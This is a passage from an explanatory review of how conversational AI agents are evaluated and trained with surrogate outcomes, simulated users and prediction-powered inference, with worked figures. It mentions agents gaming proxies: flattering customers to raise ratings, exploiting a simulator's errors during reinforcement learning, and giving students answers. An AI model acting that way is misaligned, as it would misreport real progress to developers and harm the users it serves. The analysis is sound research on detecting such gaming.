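In this invented example, S is whether a student solves the problem by the end of a conversation with a tutor, and Y is whether they pass a test a month later. The tutor also affects learning in a way that S does not measure.

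| | Current tutor | New tutor that gives answers away |
|---|---|---|
| Students who solve the problem | 60% | 90% |
| Of those, share who pass the later test | 70% | 45% |
| Of the others, share who pass | 30% | 30% |
| All students who pass | 54% | 43.5% |

A developer who knew only the current tutor's record would expect 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of the new tutor's students to pass. That would be a gain of 12 points, but the pass rate falls by more than 10 points. The new tutor's students do less of the thinking themselves, so a correct answer at the end of the conversation is weaker evidence that they will pass.

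Even if the agent has no such side effect, a common cause of high ratings and return visits can mislead a developer. Suppose half of a shop's customers are regulars, of whom 90% rate a conversation highly and 80% return. The other half are occasional customers, of whom 30% rate it highly and 20% return. In the shop's records, 65% of people who gave high ratings came back, compared with 27.5% of the others. A new agent then flatters occasional customers until 90% of them give high ratings, but this doesn't change whether they return. A developer relying on these records would predict that the return rate will rise from 50% to 61%, but it stays at 50%. Randomly assigning customers to agents wouldn't prevent this mistake, because regulars would still be more likely both to give high ratings and to return. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate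 Indices* (2024) warns that estimates of later effects come out too high when researchers ignore such causes. Short-term engagement can even rise while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

### Combining several early measures

One early measure rarely captures everything an agent does to a person, but several together may come closer. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them by how well they predict the later outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the early measures but ends too soon to observe Y. The other is a set of older records with the early measures and Y, which needn't include the treatment. The records provide an estimate of

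μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average later outcome for people with early measures s and background x. The researchers calculate this value, the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment. The difference in its average between the treated and untreated groups is then the estimated long-term effect.

If the relationship between the early measures and the long-term outcome is linear, the estimated long-term effect is the sum of the treatment's effects on the early measures, each multiplied by a coefficient from the records. Suppose the coefficient is 0.1 for solving the tutored problem and 0.6 for solving a new problem unaided the next day. A tutor that raises the first success rate by 30 points and lowers the second by 8 has an estimated long-term effect of 0.1 × 30 − 0.6 × 8, or −1.8 points, though it would have looked helpful if only the tutored problem had been measured.

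The estimate is valid if the early measures together meet Prentice's condition and the link between them and the later outcome is the same in the experiment as in the records. Those two datasets can't be used to test either assumption, because neither contains both the treatment and the later outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a job-training programme in California for which they had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and built the index from data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and public aid were enough to produce an estimate close to the programme's true long-term effect in Riverside. The standard error of the employment estimate was also 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement.

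That is a good result for evaluating a programme, but using the index as a training reward is riskier. In Athey and colleagues' example, clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases well when the advertisements in the records are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without purchases. An agent trained to raise the index would similarly be rewarded for conversations that raise it without improving the later outcome.

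Companies have had this problem without using reinforcement learning. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities compared experiences. One participant described how activity on day 7 might predict activity on day 60 in past experiments. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, after which it would no longer predict day-60 activity.

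### Practice scores and unaided exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) showed how misleading practice scores can be, in a study of nearly 1,000 real students in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems.

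The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, but its prompt included the correct solution, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than the answer. The scores below are out of 100 and are adjusted for students' earlier grades.

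| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged (the 95% interval for its effect was roughly −3 to +2 points). The safeguards therefore largely prevented the harm, but there's no sign that students learned more with GPT Tutor than with a textbook.

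Practice scores would mislead a developer about both tools. Students who used GPT Base scored higher than the textbook group in practice but lower on the exam, and the large benefit from GPT Tutor in practice didn't appear on the exam. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward for solving the tutored problem could mislead in the same way.

Bastani and colleagues think the damage more likely came from students using GPT Base as a crutch than from its mistakes. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was correct only 51% of the time, but students who used it didn't do clearly worse on exam problems whose practice versions it usually got wrong.

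Students with GPT Base didn't believe they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Therefore, neither asking them nor using a reward based on their satisfaction would have revealed the harm.

Students took the exam at the end of the same session, so the trial measured what they could do once the help was gone, not what they remembered weeks later. Some students might have caught up afterwards, or the gap might have grown.

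### A test one week later

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) waited a week before testing students. More than 6,000 students aged roughly 11 to 14 in the Tennessee district of the Khanmigo trial spent one maths lesson on a practice platform called NUMI. The platform randomly gave half of them an AI tutor that offered a first hint and, after a mistake, took them through the solution step by step. The other half saw only a worked solution.

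Separately, the platform required a randomly chosen half of the students to get three questions in a row right before moving on. It also chose at random which of two topics each student practised. The later test covered both topics, so the researchers could check whether any gain was specific to the one a student had practised.

Among students without the AI tutor, the three-in-a-row rule added 4.6 questions to the first exercise and raised the share who reached three in a row, the surrogate outcome, by 28.7 percentage points. It made almost no difference to their scores a week later. If reaching three in a row had raised a student's chance of a right answer by 20 points, the rule should have added nearly six points to later scores (0.287 × 20). An effect that large would probably have shown up, since the standard error for a similar comparison in the study was under two points. Some students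 may have reached the target by guessing or by repeating nearly identical questions, and others may have understood the material and then forgotten it.

The AI tutor's early benefits held up slightly better. Among students who had to get three answers right in a row, the tutor made a correct answer on the attempt after a mistake 8.5 percentage points more likely. A week later, 40.2% of students with the tutor correctly answered the question on their first practised exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it (p = 0.065). There was almost no difference on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised. Without the three-in-a-row rule, the tutor had no visible effect on the later test.

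One of the tutoring rewards described earlier predicts the chance that the student's next reply will be correct, which is close to what the attempt after a mistake measures. Here, students improved both on that attempt and on the later test, but the later gain was smaller and could be due to chance, and the test had only four questions. The tutor also slowed students down, so they reached less of the later material in the lesson. Oreopoulos was cautious in FutureEd's *From the Field*, describing "at least some hints that it has some positive value".

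### How people feel about a deal

A negotiating agent's reward usually depends on the price or points in a single deal. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, asked students, practitioners and members of the public what else mattered to them. The answers fell into four groups: feelings about the result, oneself, how the negotiation went, and the relationship. The researchers call these feelings together "subjective value", and they designed a questionnaire to measure it.

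Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft later used two rounds of negotiation to test whether these feelings had economic consequences (*The objective value of subjective value*, 2010). Negotiators who felt better about the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly with the other side, even after the researchers controlled for first-round earnings. Good feelings also predicted wanting to negotiate with the same person again, but economic results didn't.

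Whether partners return could change which strategy is best for an agent that may deal with the same people again. Suppose a tough agent averages 7 points a deal and 40% of its partners return after each deal, while a more considerate agent averages 6 points and 60% return. The tough agent earns a total of 7/(1 − 0.4), or about 11.7 points per partner, and the considerate one earns 6/(1 − 0.6), or 15. A reward that covers only one conversation would favour the tough agent. Counting walkaways wouldn't correct this, because these partners accept the deal and then don't come back.

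Giving the other side more points may not be enough either. Chawla and colleagues' fair reward discourages unequal scores, but in the two-round study, people's economic results didn't predict whether they wanted to negotiate again. A developer could instead base the reward on the partner's answers to the subjective-value questionnaire. Those answers would have to come from people, since language models that read the clothes-shopping conversations were poor at judging how satisfied individual customers were.

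Subjective value is itself a surrogate, and it may not meet Prentice's condition. The two-round result is a correlation, so a common cause could explain part of it. A sociable negotiator, for example, might both enjoy the first round and do well in the second. Vaccaro and Curhan also cite research in which satisfaction with one negotiation led to overconfident pride and worse performance in the next.

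An experiment could randomly assign people to a tough or a considerate agent, measure how they felt, and then record who returned and on what terms. The follow-up could last much longer than a second round. *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) compared the subjective and economic value of job-offer negotiations using outcomes in the job.

### Whether customers come back

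The τ-bench comparisons can't show whether good service by an AI agent makes customers loyal, because the researchers didn't follow their paid role-players afterwards. Experiments on search engines and social networks provide indirect evidence, because the operators of these services can see which users return.

In online experiments, early effects are usually in the same direction as later ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments. In 95% of them, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

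In two exceptions, people were more active at first but less active later. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into rephrasing their searches to get the same thing done, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A bad service agent could likewise get more messages per customer at first. Facebook removed some of its ranking system's quality checks, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

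These reassuring averages may not apply to trained agents. Most platform experiments test a change designed for other reasons. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the reward, so it is much more likely to find the rare change that improves immediate outcomes but worsens later ones. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce and that companies stop obviously bad experiments early.

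Customers who leave drop out of the data. If an agent drives away the people it serves worst, its average score may rise the following month because only the easier customers are left.

### Simulating months instead of minutes

A typical simulated counterpart can't produce these later outcomes, however natural its messages are. It starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so it can't resent an earlier bad deal or recommend the shop to a friend. It also has no alternatives to choose from. Whether a real customer returns depends on rival shops, and whether a student perseveres with a tutor may depend on how easily another chatbot will do the homework.

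Forgetting is harder to add than memory. A language model that plays a student can reread the whole lesson in its context, and a prompt stating that a month has passed doesn't remove anything. A developer can delete parts of the transcript or program a forgetting rate, but the rate has to be about right. Suppose tutor A teaches 10 new facts in each of ten weekly lessons. Tutor B teaches only 7 and spends the remaining time on review, which halves the share of facts that students forget between lessons. If students forget a share f each week and learn g new facts per lesson, they know

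g · (1 − (1 − f)^10) / f

facts at the end of the tenth lesson.

| Forgotten each week without review | Facts known with tutor A | Facts known with tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 |
| 10% | 65 | 56 |
| 30% | 32 | 37 |

If real students forget 30% a week, tutor B is better. But tutor A would score much higher with simulated students who forget nothing, and would still score higher with ones who forget 10% a week. A tutor trained with either kind of simulated student would learn to skip review.

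Some researchers have begun to simulate longer relationships. Adak and colleagues describe EduClaw-Bench, a 2026 benchmark in which a tutor works repeatedly with one simulated learner, and SimClass, which simulates a classroom of interacting characters. Such systems can test whether a tutor tracks what it taught last time or detects a student's repeated mistakes. But Adak and colleagues warn that small biases in the simulator compound across sessions and characters. Including a summary of past conversations in the prompt has a similar limit. It lets a simulated customer mention last month's refund, but how much that refund affects the customer's decision to return is still a guess.

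A simpler approach is to model only how people move between a few states, such as regular customer, occasional customer and gone, without the dialogue. Sigerson and colleagues mention using this kind of Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current one, to project results from short experiments forward. The calculation with the tough and considerate negotiators is a very small example. Its return rates would have to come from real people who had dealt with each agent. The projection would fail if people lost patience gradually, since a customer's tenth bad conversation may do more damage than the first.

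Checking any of these projections takes at least a few long experiments. A shop could keep a random group of customers on its old agent for six months and compare how many in each group still buy. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that even one such experiment could be well worth running to validate an early measure, though mainly for similar kinds of change. For example, an experiment on an agent that learned to answer faster may reveal little about one that learned to refuse refunds. If the shop retrains the new agent every month, the experiment measures the effect of a series of agents, and the last one may have served customers for only a few weeks.

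## Using a small amount of human data to correct a simulated reward

A developer who can collect a few hundred conversations with people, but not thousands, can use them to measure a simulator's error and subtract it from the simulated result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for any set of predictions, without assuming that they are accurate. The method suits a finished agent, but during training the correction goes out of date because the agent keeps changing.

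### The estimator and a worked example

Suppose the developer wants to know how often a customer-service agent would succeed with people across a large pool of tasks. The agent does N randomly drawn tasks with a simulated customer. It does another n tasks from the same pool twice, once with the simulator and once with a person. Let f be the result with the simulator and y the result with the person, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate is

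Ĥ = (mean of f over the N tasks) + (mean of y − f over the n paired tasks)

If the simulator is too lenient, the first term is too high and the second is too low by the same amount on average, so the error cancels. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

Var(Ĥ) = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Suppose the success rate is 0.78 across 10,000 simulated conversations. On 200 tasks run both in simulation and with people, the rate is 0.78 in simulation and 0.64 with people. The corrected estimate is 0.78 + (0.64 − 0.78) = 0.64, which equals the plain human average only because the simulated rate is the same on both sets of tasks. If the 200 tasks happened to be easier, with rates of 0.81 in simulation and 0.66 with people, the corrected estimate would be 0.78 + (0.66 − 0.81) = 0.63. Any gain in precision comes from using the simulated rates to adjust for how easy or hard the 200 tasks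 were.

The simulated conversations therefore have to cover tasks that no person attempted. Running the same 200 tasks 50 times each would also produce 10,000 conversations, but the simulated averages would almost cancel, leaving only the human average. τ-bench has only 165 tasks, so anyone using it would need to write many more.

The human results alone have a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/200), or 0.034. In this example, the correction reduces that error only if the correlation between simulated and human results across tasks is above 0.44. At a correlation of 0.6, the two results differ on about 36 of the 200 tasks, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.029. At a correlation of 0.2, they differ on about 68 tasks and the standard error rises to 0.040, so the developer would have done better to use the human results alone.

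### A weight for weak simulators

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by giving the simulated results a weight, w:

Ĥ = w · (mean of f over the N tasks) + (mean of y − w · f over the n paired tasks)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. The weight with the smallest variance is

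w = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(f))

and with that weight, if ρ is the correlation between y and f, the variance is

Var(Ĥ) = (Var(y)/n) · (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

| Correlation | Best weight | Standard error, people alone | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, weighted correction | Number of human tasks needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 309 |
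| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 208 |

Running more simulated conversations would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the human sample would be equivalent to one at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large, which is 312 tasks at a correlation of ρ = 0.6. Making the simulator better at predicting people would help much more.

The developer has to estimate the best weight from the same small human sample, which adds error. The *PPI++* paper's claim that its margins of error "always improve" on those from human data alone holds only for large samples, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed outcomes, the weighted estimate beats the human average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 paired tasks and 0.24 for 20. Using the same conversations to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also tends to make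 the margin of error too narrow. A developer can avoid this by choosing the weight on one half of the data and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves.

### Modest gains in practice

Most tests of the method with language models have used surveys and psychology experiments. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed treating the models' answers as extra, less informative observations alongside those from people, and applied this to decisions in moral dilemmas. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

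Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had language models answer questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The uncorrected averages were wrong by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers built the simulated respondents. A weighted correction based on 100 human answers cut the error to about 3–5%. But it raised the effective sample size by 14% at best, and the unweighted correction lowered it by 32–43% on average. The best weights for the models' answers averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses the same weighted correction for survey simulators built from small pilot studies.

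Conversations may not allow much larger gains, because people's results vary so much. Dou and colleagues found 35.3% disagreement between participants on the same maths problem, which limits the correlation between two people's results to about 0.29. A simulator that behaved exactly like another real student would do no better unless it had information about the particular person. Averaging many runs of each task could raise the limit to about 0.54, so the correlation of 0.6 in the worked example is optimistic.

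Broska and colleagues also show how to choose the cheapest mix of human and simulated data. Dou and colleagues put the cost of simulated evaluation at 3% of the cost of human evaluation. At that price and a correlation of 0.6, the cheapest mix gives the same precision as human data alone for about 18% less money. Below a correlation of about 0.34, using only human data is cheaper.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) is closer to agent testing, since it also scores a policy. It pairs a small number of real robot trials with simulated versions of them and adds many more simulated trials. To compare two agents, one could use the software in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), which combines a randomised experiment with model predictions. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair,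 and the predictions only make it more precise.

A correction can make the average accurate but leave the estimates for some groups wrong. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet survey, correcting a fine-tuned model's answers reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The customer-service agent that did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English would need a separate correction for them, using enough of their own conversations.

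### Why the correction goes out of date

A correction measured before an agent is trained further can be wrong afterward, as happened with the bargaining agents of 2017. The imitator averaged 5.4 points with the simulator and 4.7 with people, so the correction was −0.7. Reinforcement learning then raised the simulated score to 7.1. The old correction would have predicted 6.4 points with people, but the trained agent got 4.3. A larger human sample from before training would have made the prediction more precise, but it would not have fixed this error, because the gap between simulated and human scores had grown to 2.8 points.

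Subtracting an average correction of 0.14 from every reward doesn't improve training either, because it leaves the differences between conversations unchanged. A useful correction has to differ between conversations. Hullman and colleagues describe a method from Ludwig and colleagues that learns how a model's error depends on its input. A developer could similarly learn that the simulator is most lenient when an agent repeats a demand, and reduce the reward in those conversations. But the learned correction will be least reliable for behaviour that is rare in the human data, and an agent could learn to exploit its errors as it exploits the simulator's.

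The same limit applies to Vaccaro and Curhan's plan to use smaller human samples to correct the results of large experiments between AI negotiators. The human samples have to cover several combinations of warmth and dominance, because a correction measured with warm agents may not apply to cold ones.

### Checking with people during training

These limits suggest a procedure for training:

1. Before training, divide the human conversations into separate sets for building the simulator and for checking it, with different people and tasks in each.
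2. Test the starting agent with people and with the simulator on the same randomly chosen tasks.
3. Save the agent at several points in training. At each point, have new people talk to it and repeat the comparison.
4. Stop if the simulated score has risen since the last check but the human score hasn't. Return to the last version that did better with people.
5. Use the conversations from that check to improve the simulator, and collect new ones for the next check.
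6. Test the final agent on people whose conversations played no part in any earlier decision.

The fine-tuning and correction data must be separate because prediction-powered inference assumes that the predictor hasn't learned from the human results used to correct it. A simulator fine-tuned on those results would look more accurate than it is. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. That split was best for estimating an average, but a developer who mainly wants a good training partner might use more for fine-tuning. The last step matters because when several versions are compared on one human sample, the best score is probably due partly to chance.

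Checking several times during training is better than checking once at the end. A single late check of the agent trained with a low-temperature simulated customer would have revealed the damage but not the earlier, better version.

With 200 human conversations per check, the difference between two success rates near 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A check of this size is enough to show that a 20-point gain in simulation has brought no gain with people, but not to detect a five-point gap. Small drops will occur by chance, so the developer should decide in advance how large a drop, or how many in a row, will stop training. At the $5.33 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, each check would cost about $1,070.

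In their τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues also call for human validation during development. However, the full procedure seems untested, and nobody has shown how many human checks are worth paying for.

### Other ways to limit the damage

The developer can also penalise the agent for moving away from human-like behaviour, as Cicero's designers did. This limits how quickly a correction goes out of date. Suppose κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the old and new policies' messages, summed over a conversation. For a reward between 0 and 1, the average score can't change by more than √(κ/2). If κ is 0.02 with both people and the simulator, each average score can change by at most 0.1, and the correction by at most 0.2. But this also means the agent can't improve by more than 0.1. A looser penalty allows larger gains, but the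 limit on how far the correction can change becomes too wide to be useful.

The evidence from people is encouraging but indirect, because neither Cicero's games nor the 2017 bargaining study's tests of planning isolated the effect of a penalty.

An agent that learns directly from human conversations needs no simulator. The simplest method is to imitate what people wrote. In both the 2017 and 2018 bargaining studies, agents that only imitated earned more from people than agents that went on to practise against a simulator. But imitation also copies people's mistakes. Suh and colleagues describe another method, in which the agent writes one reply at a time to recorded conversations and receives a reward for each reply. The agent has no simulated user to exploit, but the recordings don't include the person's answer to its new reply, so it is hard to reward a question whose benefit comes three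 turns later.

An uncertainty-aware simulator tries to recognise when it is guessing. One design trains several simulators on different samples of human conversations and lowers the reward when they disagree:

reward = (average of the simulators' scores) − k · (standard deviation of their scores)

Suppose five simulated bargainers accept a demand for 5 of 10 points with probabilities of 73%, 74%, 75%, 76% and 77%. They accept a demand for 9 points with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The average scores are 3.75 points for the smaller demand and 4.5 for the larger, so ordinary training would lead to the larger demand. With k = 1, the rewards fall to about 3.7 and 1.7, and training leads to the smaller demand.

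The penalty works only where the simulators disagree, so it can't catch an error they all share. In the bargaining studies and Suh and colleagues' experiment, people tested negotiators and assistants that didn't use this method, so those studies can't show whether it helps.

There is better evidence for changing the training partner than for uncertainty penalties, since training with fine-tuned simulators and training with tougher bargaining partners both did better in tests with people. Cross-simulator tests are practical to run between human checks.

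### When human trials are costly or risky

Simulation lets an agent practise conversations that would be too dangerous to practise on real people. A half-trained agent shouldn't advise a fraud victim who is about to transfer their savings, and a researcher can't ethically put volunteers in that position. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists simulating such sensitive situations as a benefit of using language models in psychology. Simulation can also produce thousands of examples of a problem that real customers have once a year.

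These cases also have the fewest human results to use for a correction. A simulator is more useful here for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. If a simulated fraud victim gets the agent to approve the transfer, a developer can read the transcript, judge whether a real person might say the same things, and fix the fault. A thousand simulated conversations without a failure are much weaker evidence that the agent will handle real people safely, because the simulator may never have produced what a frightened person would say.

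Simulation can also help researchers find and fix problems, such as confusing instructions, before an expensive trial. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) presents a tool that looks for flaws in planned experiments using simulated participants and the reasoning they produce before answering. In a study with 12 experienced researchers, the tool often found problems that the researchers had otherwise discovered only in human pilots or further interviews. It did so even when the simulated participants' realism was doubtful.

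### Uses that need only a ranking, and uses that need the level

If rankings from simulation hold for real people, they are enough for choosing which of ten prompts to test with people first, or for dropping the weakest versions of an agent. A mistake wastes some time, and the human test can still reveal a bad choice. Training also depends on rankings, but they have to stay correct for each new set of policies that training produces.

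Large differences are easier to rank. Hullman and colleagues cite experiments by Manning and colleagues in which language models predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects in social situations such as bargaining over a mug, and the two errors were among the smaller effects. Models can also show differences where people show none. Hullman and colleagues discuss a replication of 156 studies in which models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant with people.

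A simulator that seems realistic can still rank agents wrongly. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulator, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to excuse one agent's errors. Measures from four earlier studies detected at most six of them. None detected the favouritism towards one agent, although it changed the agents' ranks. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed the faults. They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions and found that the one that ranked agents best was not the one most faithful to the users.

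Other decisions depend on the success rate itself. A company that will launch an agent only if it completes at least 60% of requests would be badly misled by the uncorrected 78% in the worked example. The corrected 64% has a 95% margin of about six points, so the true rate could still be below 60%. Budgets for refunds and for staff to handle failed requests also depend on the success rate, as does any comparison with human staff, whose success rate is measured with real customers.
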